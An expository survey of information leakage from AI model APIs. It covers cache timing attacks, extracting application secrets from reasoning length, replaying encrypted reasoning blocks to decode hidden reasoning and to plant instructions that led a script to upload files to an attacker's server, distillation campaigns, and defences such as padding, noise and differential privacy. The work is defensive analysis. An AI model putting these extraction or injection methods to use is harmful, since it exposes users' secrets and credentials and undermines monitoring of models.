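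It is less clear whether an attacker can recover an unknown prompt this way. In principle, an attacker could guess the next token, check whether it was in the cache and repeat, but Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating the measurement was also difficult because sending a guess adds it to the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits three earlier attacks with reconstructing prompts every time. But according to Gu and colleagues, one of those attacks ran without network delays, cleared the cache between attempts and needed over 200 measurements per token.

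*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) extends the idea to systems that also reuse text from the middle of a prompt, such as retrieved documents. In its controlled tests, a correct guess produced a clearly faster reply, but the attacker had only 21 candidate tokens to choose from, and the right one was always among them. The tests show that timing can confirm a guess, but an attacker would still have to come up with the right one.

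### Caches in 2026

*Governing the KV Cache* traces the leak to services looking up cached text by its tokens alone, without checking which account sent them. Adding a secret value for each account to the lookup fixes this, because the same text then has a different address for each customer. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that by 2026 the main providers had limited cache sharing to requests from the same account.

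This protects customers with separate accounts from one another, but not people who share an account. Resellers often pass many users' requests through one account, and someone with a stolen key can probe the owner's cache. A web page with hidden instructions could also make an AI agent test which prompts its owner has sent and pass on the results.

A busy server makes the timing harder to read. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured pairs of cached and uncached requests on a vLLM server that real users were also using. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs, where 50% would mean no signal. This fell to 63% when two additional programs sent continuous requests, and to 59% with eight. Tests on quiet laboratory machines may therefore overstate what an attacker could do in practice.

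An attacker can get a clearer signal by timing a queue of requests than by timing a single one. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, point out that a server processes requests in steps, each with a token limit, and starts the next step as soon as it finishes the last. If the text of one request is already in the cache, every request waiting behind it moves forward. On an idle server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

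Sun and Xiao's attacker surrounds a guess with short requests and counts how many steps the server takes to answer them all. This count is much less sensitive to delays than a time in milliseconds. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for certainty. With recorded real traffic filling up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Delaying the reply to the guess would not prevent this, because the attacker reads the result from the other requests.

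The attack is hard to carry out because no other customer's request may arrive while the burst is entering the queue. On their test server, one such burst contained 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. Commercial services add a further difficulty by spreading requests over many machines. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could detect each other's work at all. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, and tried to tell which they had sent from the timing of other short requests sent around it. The long prompt's own response time distinguished the two cases with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997, but the other requests showed no effect beyond measurement noise. A cache hit would change the server's work by less than the long prompt did, so it should be even harder to detect this way.

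Sun and Xiao also proved a limit on any shared cache. If a customer's reply arrives sooner because someone else sent the same text, the customer can tell that someone else sent it. A service that hides this completely can still save computation, but it can't pass any of the benefit on to customers through faster replies or lower prices.

### How long a model reasons

The length of a reply can leak information even if its individual tokens do not. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who found that the number of tokens in a translation can indicate the language. An observer can estimate that number from the total response time. With reasoning models, a user can make the length depend on a secret.

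The cryptographer Matthew Green demonstrated such a leak in May 2026 in the blog post *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*. An application's instructions contained an eight-bit secret and told the model never to disclose it. Green, as the user, asked the model to look at one of the bits while reasoning, then do a short calculation if it was 0 or a long checksum if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model could follow the request without stating the secret.

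Green made 80 attempts, ten for each bit. The number of reasoning tokens separated the ones from the zeros. So did the size of the encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic send to the customer's program so that the program can return it on the next turn. The time each reply took to begin gave a similar signal.

The developer of an application can see the token count and the encrypted reasoning, but wrote the instructions and so already knows the secret. Someone using the application through a chat window usually can't see the token count or the reasoning, so the response time matters most for them.

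Response times vary, but an attacker can reduce errors by repeating the measurement. If a single reading is right 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent readings is right about 98% of the time. The method is slow for anything longer than a password or a short code. A 1,000-character system prompt, stored at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 requests even with perfect readings, although an attacker could skip many of them by guessing predictable words.

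Green extracted only secrets placed in the application's own instructions. Green tried to recover the providers' system prompts but failed because, by Green's account, the models have none when used through the API, although they readily generate fake ones. Green didn't try the public chat websites, which do have them. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security problem but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

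Better encryption would not close this channel. It could stop customers from reusing encrypted reasoning in other conversations, which Green also found possible, and padding could hide the size of the encrypted text. But the model would still do more reasoning for a 1 than for a 0, which would increase the response time and the bill. The provider would have to make the amount of reasoning independent of the secret, or stop the model from reasoning about the secret at all. Green notes that deciding whether to allow a request often requires reasoning too, so the time a model takes to refuse could also depend on the secret.

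## Hidden reasoning and copying a model from its answers

The encrypted reasoning whose size Green measured contains everything the model wrote while working on a task. Providers withhold this text partly to protect their investment, because a competitor can train another model to imitate the reasoning steps, which the answer alone doesn't show. The reasoning may also repeat private data or discuss a dangerous subject that the model leaves out of its reply. Training a model to keep such material out of its reasoning too could teach it to disguise that reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

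### Why customers store text they can't read

Many APIs are stateless, meaning the provider's server keeps no record of a conversation between requests. The customer's program stores the transcript and sends it again with each new message. This reduces the storage needed on the server and suits customers who don't want the provider to keep their data.

If the service discards hidden reasoning after each turn, the model loses anything it wrote only there, as the hangman hosts lost their secret words. The provider therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block. The program returns the block with the next message, and the provider decrypts it so the model can continue from where it stopped.

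Each block also carries an authentication tag, a short code that the provider computes from the block with a secret key. The customer can't read the reasoning, and if anyone changes a single character of a block, its tag no longer matches and the API rejects it.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected every altered block but accepted an unaltered one from an older session, even a session under a different account. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number. Green then gave only the block from that session to a new session under another account, and the number appeared there.

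That test showed that the model could read a replayed block, but Green couldn't use this to extract secrets. If the original instructions told the model not to disclose something, the model mostly still withheld it after the replay.

### What the blocks contained

By August 2026 other researchers had built a working attack that exploited the gap. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that models could also accept blocks from other models of the same provider. Claude models accepted one another's blocks, except that blocks from Fable 5 worked only with Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all the earlier GPT models in the test, and the Gemini models accepted blocks from any other Gemini model.

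Providers train their cheaper models less thoroughly than their strongest ones to keep their reasoning private. The researchers exploited this by passing a strong model's block of encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which copied out the text. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the provider decrypts the block so that a model can read its own earlier reasoning.

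An attacker could also use blocks from other people's conversations. Developers often publish logs of sessions in which an AI agent worked on their code, and many leave the encrypted blocks in. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. Much of the personal data belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but sessions by real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

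Only 0.3% of the blocks contained a leak, but 4.9% of the sessions did, because a session had 47 blocks on average. Leaks often occurred when a developer asked an agent to remove private data before publication, because the model listed that data in its hidden reasoning. The developer could then check the visible text, find no private data and publish the hidden list without knowing it existed.

Replay could also carry instructions into someone else's session. An attacker could get a model to reason about a harmful instruction, then put the resulting block in a shared log. If another person resumed that session, their model would treat the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning. In a controlled test, a user asked for a script to edit a presentation, and the script also uploaded the file to an attacker's server, although nothing in the earlier visible conversation mentioned uploading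 it.

### Checking that the recovered text is genuine

The researchers had no original reasoning to compare with their copies, so they compared lengths. A complete copy should contain about as many tokens as the provider reported for billing. A blog post by co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner, also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, gives the results for 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio of recovered to reported tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of the copies were within 5% of the reported length.

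The published logs provide better evidence that the words match than length does, since a paraphrase could also be the right length. The decoded blocks from real users' sessions contained 704 private items, and all but 64 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. A model that received only the block could hardly have guessed someone's API key, so these matches indicate that the decoded text was largely genuine.

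The other 64 items are harder to confirm because they are missing from the visible conversation, just as a password the decoding model made up would be. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these items came from information the model had stored from earlier conversations, or that users had deleted them from the visible text before publishing.

### Tying a block to its conversation

The flaw was that the tag confirmed what a block contained but not where it came from. In simplified form, with MAC (message authentication code) standing for the function that produces the tag,

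tag = MAC(key, block)

The same block therefore passed the check wherever anyone submitted it. The repair is to include the context in the calculation:

tag = MAC(key, block, account, session)

Suppose Bob copies a block from a log that Alice published and sends it to the API. The provider knows from the login that the request comes from Bob, so it computes the tag with his account number. The tag on the block was computed with Alice's account number, so the two don't match and the API rejects the block. The provider doesn't have to store anything for this check, because the account number comes with every request.

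Tying a block to a session is harder, because customers have good reasons to change a conversation. They may delete old messages to save space, continue from an earlier point in two different ways, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. If the tag covered the whole transcript, each of these changes would invalidate later blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block to the one before it instead. If τₙ is the reasoning in one block, the next block's tag would also cover

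H(account, session, H(τₙ, salt₂), salt₁)

Here H is a hash, as in the hangman host's commitment, and the salts are extra values mixed into it. A block taken out of its conversation fails the check because the wrong block precedes it. To let customers delete old messages, the provider would check only that the remaining blocks are in the right order. It could do this by storing one short summary hash of the session instead of the session itself.

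This binding protects Alice from Bob, but it doesn't protect the provider, because Alice can still replay her own conversation in full and in order, then ask the model about its reasoning. The model must receive the decrypted text, so whether she succeeds depends on how well the provider has trained it to refuse. Keeping the reasoning on the provider's server and giving the customer only a reference number would stop people from passing blocks around, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

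Old blocks need a separate remedy, because their tags include no account or session. The researchers recommend retiring the old keys, which would make every published block permanently unreadable. Retiring them would also break old conversations that customers still want to continue, so providers could issue new blocks to customers who prove that a session is theirs.

Providers repaired the flaw before the paper appeared, and the original attack no longer worked by August 2026. According to Beurer-Kellner's post, a block now generally passes the check only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's API has since started to drop the reasoning that follows an edited message. The company also checks whether what the model sends to external tools includes the hidden text.

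In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and an outsider with a new method could do better, as the August researchers did after Green had failed.

### Whether to hide the reasoning at all

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an agent works unattended, its reasoning often contains the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, so hiding the reasoning delays intervention.

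Providers offer summaries instead of the hidden reasoning itself, but the decoded text showed that these can mislead. On a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics contest, the summary for Claude Opus 4.8 described a systematic solution that started from the side lengths. In the decoded reasoning, the model recognised the problem and stated the answer, 60, before doing any geometry. A customer who relied on the summary would have thought the model had worked out an answer that it had in fact recalled.

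Panfilov and colleagues see some benefit in letting a model reason about a dangerous subject without showing the user that reasoning. They suggest providers could stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so many more people could study it. Some of it would be hard to follow, since parts of the GPT-5 reasoning they decoded were clipped, barely grammatical fragments.

### Copying through ordinary answers

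Distillation can train a new model, called the student, on ordinary answers, without any hidden text. Unlike attacks that solve for a model's parameters, it doesn't recover the original's weights, but the student can acquire some of the original's abilities. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it, the information leaks through the answers the service is meant to give, so the provider can't close the leak and still sell the service.

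Reasoning makes the copying more effective. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, who sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and used the results to train a small open "student" model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Trained on the answers alone, the student solved 68.4% of the problems in a mathematics test. The researchers then trained another model to write plausible reasoning based on GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers and summaries. A student trained on this invented reasoning solved 76.0%.

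The gain shows why reasoning is worth protecting, but also that encryption protects only part of its value. The researchers reconstructed a useful substitute from text that OpenAI meant to show, without ever seeing the real reasoning. The real reasoning is probably more useful still. O’Shei reports that when OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries.

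Real reasoning was also cheap to obtain through the replay flaw. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720. Anyone who took the blocks from public logs would not have had to pay for the stronger model to produce them.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies began complaining publicly about large distillation campaigns in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google detected a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

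Anthropic gave the most detailed description in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request data traced to particular researchers |
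| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

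Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge whose requests Anthropic counted. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and described its evidence, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It also had a stake in the conclusion, because it already favoured restricting sales of advanced chips to China and cited the campaigns in support of those restrictions.

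In an April memo, the White House described industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models and warned that foreign companies could release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the attack to between 22 April and 5 June.

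Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest claim in a joint advisory in September. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

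The dates in the advisory can't all be right. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, while R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the two American models would still fall outside the stated period.

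On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign that used the replay flaw. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July, about a month after Green's post. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) describes how the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model transcribe it in another. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

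OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link in its post, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. OpenAI's account of the method is easier to believe than its attribution to Moonshot, because independent researchers had shown that the method worked.

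### How much the copied data contributed

The dispute has centred on Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released in mid-July 2026 that led a ranking for web programming. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The September advisory repeated the claim about Fable 5.

Moonshot denied the accusation. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the company's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, attributed K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Huang also described a training method that, by Moonshot's account, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as earlier methods got out of 40 trillion. The report also says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who publicly attacked K3 for reducing the profits of leading AI companies, conceded that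 distillation could not account for its performance. His concession carries some weight because OpenAI was among the accusers.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public only 15 days before K3. That is far too little time to train such a model from the beginning, but developers usually add data from other models in the last stage of training. The timing therefore limits what Fable 5 could have contributed but doesn't rule out a contribution. Anthropic's accusation also concerned earlier Claude models, to which the timing argument doesn't apply.

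The same argument weakens any link between K3 and the campaign that OpenAI stopped. The campaign's busiest days came after K3's release, so most of the reasoning extracted then could have helped only a later model.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central to the Chinese companies' work. Scale is a poor measure of what the data contributed. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. But 10,000 prompts were enough to change a small model's mathematics score by several points, so a small share of the data can have a large effect, though the effect could be much smaller on a model that is already strong.

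Other critics questioned whether copying answers is theft. The experts Shen cites called the accusations "political" and "reckless", noting that nobody owns a copyright in a model's output and that distillation is common in the industry. Their objection doesn't address the complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service, which would hold even if the data helped very little.

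Panfilov and colleagues looked for evidence in K3 itself. They started K3's reasoning on a problem with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, let K3 write the rest, and measured how many short phrases K3's answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer. They did the same with Inkling, another open model, and used Inkling's reasoning to start K3's. The table shows the average overlap on 15 scientific problems and 15 others.

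| Model tested | Reasoning started by | Problems | Overlap without the start | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Scientific | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Scientific | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Scientific | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |

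A few words of Opus's reasoning made K3's answers clearly more like Opus's. Opus's reasoning had little effect on Inkling, and Inkling's had little effect on K3, so continuing another model's work doesn't by itself explain the shift. K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were also much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash at predicting the decoded text of Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers call these results suggestive but inconclusive. They tested few problems and had only decoded copies of the original reasoning. K3 could also have picked up Claude's style from the large amount of Claude's writing on the public web, without any campaign by Moonshot. A shared style also would not show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. Only Moonshot could measure that, by retraining K3 without the disputed data and comparing the two models.

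## Defences and what they cost

Tying encrypted reasoning to the conversation it came from stopped strangers from replaying it and took little away from most honest customers. Other defences often take away more, because the secret leaks through the same response the customer is paying for.

The argument that operators can limit leakage but never eliminate it rests on three claims, each true of some services and false of others. The claims are that a useful answer must depend on the secret, that any such answer reveals something about the secret, and that a user who asks enough questions can combine what the answers reveal.

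Some useful answers don't depend on the secret. A password-reset form can display "if this address has an account, we have emailed it a link" for every address. A stranger who enters an address doesn't learn whether it has an account, while the account's owner receives the link in a mailbox the stranger can't open.

An answer that depends on the secret always reveals some information about it, because a response that is more likely under one possible secret than another changes the odds between them. But the information may be harmless. Suppose a shop asks an identity service whether a customer is over 18. The past century contains about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so identifying one takes about 15.2 bits, and a yes-or-no reply reveals at most 1 bit. Asking again the same day reveals nothing more. Private set intersection, which showed each player in a strategy game only the units in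 view, also limits the answer to a permitted part of the secret. However, the operator has to consider what a user could learn by combining questions. A shop that asked about a 17-year-old every day would learn the exact date of birth when the reply changed.

A service can also limit total leakage by refusing to answer after a set number of queries. A bank card that locks after three wrong attempts gives a thief a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit PIN, if all PINs are equally likely. The limit protects each card better than it protects the bank, since someone with 10,000 stolen cards can expect to unlock three. The Ladder leaderboard instead limits total leakage by displaying a new score only when it clearly improves on the previous best.

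The pessimistic argument is strongest for a service that answers many different questions about the same data. Suppose a hospital reports how many patients in any chosen group have diabetes. Comparing the counts for two groups that differ only by Alice reveals whether she has it. Changing each count by a few patients at random would hide that difference, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if there are n patients and the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct nearly all the records. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so errors of two or three patients would offer little protection. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains that this result, later called the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, applies even to totals and averages that don't seem revealing.

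### Fewer distinguishable responses

One defence is to reduce the number of different responses a user can receive. A login page does this by showing the same error for a wrong username and a wrong password, and a prediction service does it by rounding its confidence scores.

The number of possible replies limits how much each reply can leak, which helps explain why rounding often protects less than hoped. A confidence given to five decimals has 100,001 possible values, so it can leak up to 16.6 bits. With two decimals, it has 101 possible values and can leak up to 6.7 bits. Removing three decimals therefore lowers the limit by only 60%, and an attacker might make up for that with two and a half times as many queries.

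Rounding barely protects the lender's model from the earlier example, which had a constant of 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1. If the service rounds its three confidences to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, an attacker who solves the same equations gets a constant of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. For the applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, the copied model returns a confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.82 from the original.

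Tramèr and colleagues found that, on real data, rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone. For neural networks, *ES Attack* (2020) reports that rounding to two decimals lowered the accuracy of the copies by only 0.3% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

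Rounding worked better for classification trees, because an attacker can't tell two leaves apart if their confidences round to the same value. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, but two trees required rounding to two decimals.

An attacker needs many more queries to copy a model if the service returns only the label. For linear models with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 label-only queries on average to build a copy that matched the original on over 99% of inputs, compared with 41 when they could see the confidence. Label-only attacks took about 26,000 queries for models with more classes and about 108,000 for small neural networks. The extra queries may make copying unprofitable, but honest customers can no longer pick out uncertain predictions for a person to check. Labels also still leak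 information about which examples were in the training data, as the attacks with disturbed inputs showed.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much a provider protects a language model by withholding log-probabilities while still accepting a logit bias. Their best attack with log-probabilities needed one query for every four logits and recovered each logit to 23 bits of precision. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still adjust the biases and see which token scores highest. The best attack using this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many, and recovered each logit to 18 bits.

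The amount of information in each reply limits how much that attack could be improved. If a customer can bias 300 tokens at a time, each reply identifies one of about 300 tokens and so reveals at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. Under simplifying assumptions about the logits, recovering each logit to 18 bits of precision therefore takes at least 3 queries. Removing the logit bias would prevent these attacks, but customers use it to control what a model writes, for example to keep its output in a required format.

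An operator can also undo this kind of defence by explaining a short answer. Many developers use a language model to grade other models' outputs automatically. A grade from 1 to 10 reveals at most 3.3 bits of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, describes attackers who ask the grader to explain how it identifies errors and weighs factors, then train another model on the explanation. A grader that returned only the grade would leak far less, but developers could not check why a response had failed.

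### Less variation in time and size

A service can hide differences in timing by delaying every reply until the slowest possible one would be ready, but if the slowest takes a minute, every customer waits a minute. A compromise is to release replies only at fixed intervals, such as every ten seconds. A delay of up to a minute then has six possible values, instead of 60,000 when measured in milliseconds, so it can leak at most 2.6 bits instead of 15.9. The average customer waits about five seconds longer. An attacker can still learn more by asking more questions, gaining up to 2.6 bits from each.

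McDonald and Bar Or compared three ways to hide a conversation's topic from someone eavesdropping on streamed replies, including the random text described earlier. They report results for GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and hard to protect, so other models may do better. Guessing would again score about 50%.

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
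| Five tokens in each message | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random text and dummy packets use extra bandwidth, and sending tokens in groups of five makes the text appear in jumps. McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy packets to a constant delay because dummy packets don't slow down the real tokens.

Random padding hides individual tokens better than it hides the length of a whole reply. If the service adds a random number of characters, from 0 to 31, to each message, the length of one message reveals little about its token. Over a reply of 400 messages, the padding adds up to about 6,200 characters, with a standard deviation of about 185. A reply of 500 messages has about 7,750 characters of padding, so the second reply is still obviously longer.

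A system can also update its information less often, but this may not help if the attacker needs only a rough pattern. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, studied what an iPhone app without special permissions can infer from figures that iOS gives every app, such as total memory and network use. Their attack identified which of 100 apps was on screen with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7% accuracy.

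The researchers then reduced how often the system refreshed these figures to a rate they considered normal for a harmless app. Accuracy stayed above 98% for apps and 90% for websites. Opening an app or loading a page probably changes memory and network use for long enough that even infrequent readings show a recognisable pattern.

### Noise and averaging

Adding random noise to the same figures was more effective. At one noise level, Xu and colleagues reduced the attack's accuracy on websites to about 30%, still above the 1% expected from guessing. They warn that noise also makes the figures less accurate for legitimate apps that need them.

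Noise protects a single reply better than it protects a series. Suppose each reply is the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n replies has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Taking the square root gives

standard deviation of the average = σ / √n

For example, suppose the true count is either 40 or 41 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A single reply gives almost no information about which is correct. The average of 100 replies has a standard deviation of 1, and the average of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 40 from 41.

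An attacker can average out noise by repeating a query only if the noise is fresh each time, so a service can add the same noise whenever a prompt is repeated. Carlini and colleagues tested this defence on logits. More noise made the weight matrix recovered by the attack less accurate, but it also makes the logits less useful to customers.

An attacker may be able to avoid fixed noise by asking for the same fact in another way. For example, an attacker who wants the number of patients over 40 can ask for the number of men over 40 and the number of women over 40. Each reply has its own error, so adding them gives a second estimate of the total. To prevent this, the operator would have to recognise every combination of questions that leads to the same fact.

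Noise can also make a model look larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by extending the final matrix and filling the extra places in the hidden vector with random numbers. They kept the added weights too small to affect the model's predictions noticeably. If a service drew new random numbers for every request, an attacker could repeat each prompt and average the replies, which would shrink the directions added by the noise but not the real ones.

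Storing a model's weights with fewer bits doesn't hide the model's width, because rounding the entries of a matrix doesn't change its dimensions. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from Llama 7B whether it used 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a rule for how much noise is enough to protect one person's record. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that it came from the problem of publishing accurate statistics about a group without exposing its members. This problem remains even if an organisation fully controls who can obtain its data and what they use it for.

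A method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one person's record and any set of responses R,

P(response in R | first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(response in R | second dataset)

The rule applies in both directions, so adding or removing Alice's record can't make any response much more or less likely. If ε is 0, her record has no effect on the responses, which is noninterference for that record. If ε is 0.1, her record can change the probability of any response by a factor of at most 1.105. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Alice's record was in the data could become at most 52.5% sure. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%.

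One person can change the hospital's diabetes count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. For ε = 0.1, this is about 14 patients, which hardly matters if the true count is 1,000.

The privacy guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. If each of two answers can change the odds by a factor of e^ε, together they can change them by e^(2ε), so the values of ε add up. A hundred answers with ε = 0.1 each total 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and guarantees almost nothing. A more careful calculation gives a total of about 6.3 for the same answers, if the operator accepts a chance of about one in a million that this lower limit fails.

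An operator therefore sets a limit on the total ε, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when users have used it up. Suppose the hospital divides a budget of 1 equally among 1,000 answers. If the ε values simply add up, each answer can have an ε of only 0.001, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400 patients, which would make a count of 1,000 unrecognisable. With a fixed budget, the hospital has to give fewer answers if it wants them to be accurate.

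Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about people in general. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to develop a disease, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who were never in the study. Differential privacy also protects a secret less well when it appears in several records. If five records contain the same family's address, the limit for all five together is e^(5ε), compared with e^ε for one record.

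Protecting the training data also does not protect the model. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private for the people in the data, but a customer can still recover all the weights from the responses. Applying differential privacy to the weights would require models with slightly different weights to give nearly the same responses. Tramèr and colleagues left open how this would work and how large a privacy budget it would need.

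Differential privacy suits a guessing game no better than noninterference does, because the replies have to depend on the hidden answer.

### Rate limits and detection

Limiting the number of queries per account works only if an attacker can't easily open more accounts. The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A developer could easily send that many in ordinary work, so a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would also have blocked many legitimate customers.

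A limit on requests can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many logit-bias requests a customer can send for each prompt. If the provider set the limit at a fifth of the model's width, a customer who reached it could multiply by five and learn the width, so the limit can't depend on the true width. To catch someone who divides the requests among several accounts, the provider would also have to keep a shared record of all customers' queries, which creates a new privacy risk.

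Providers look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built classifiers for these patterns and shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Genuine students and researchers now have to pass the same checks.

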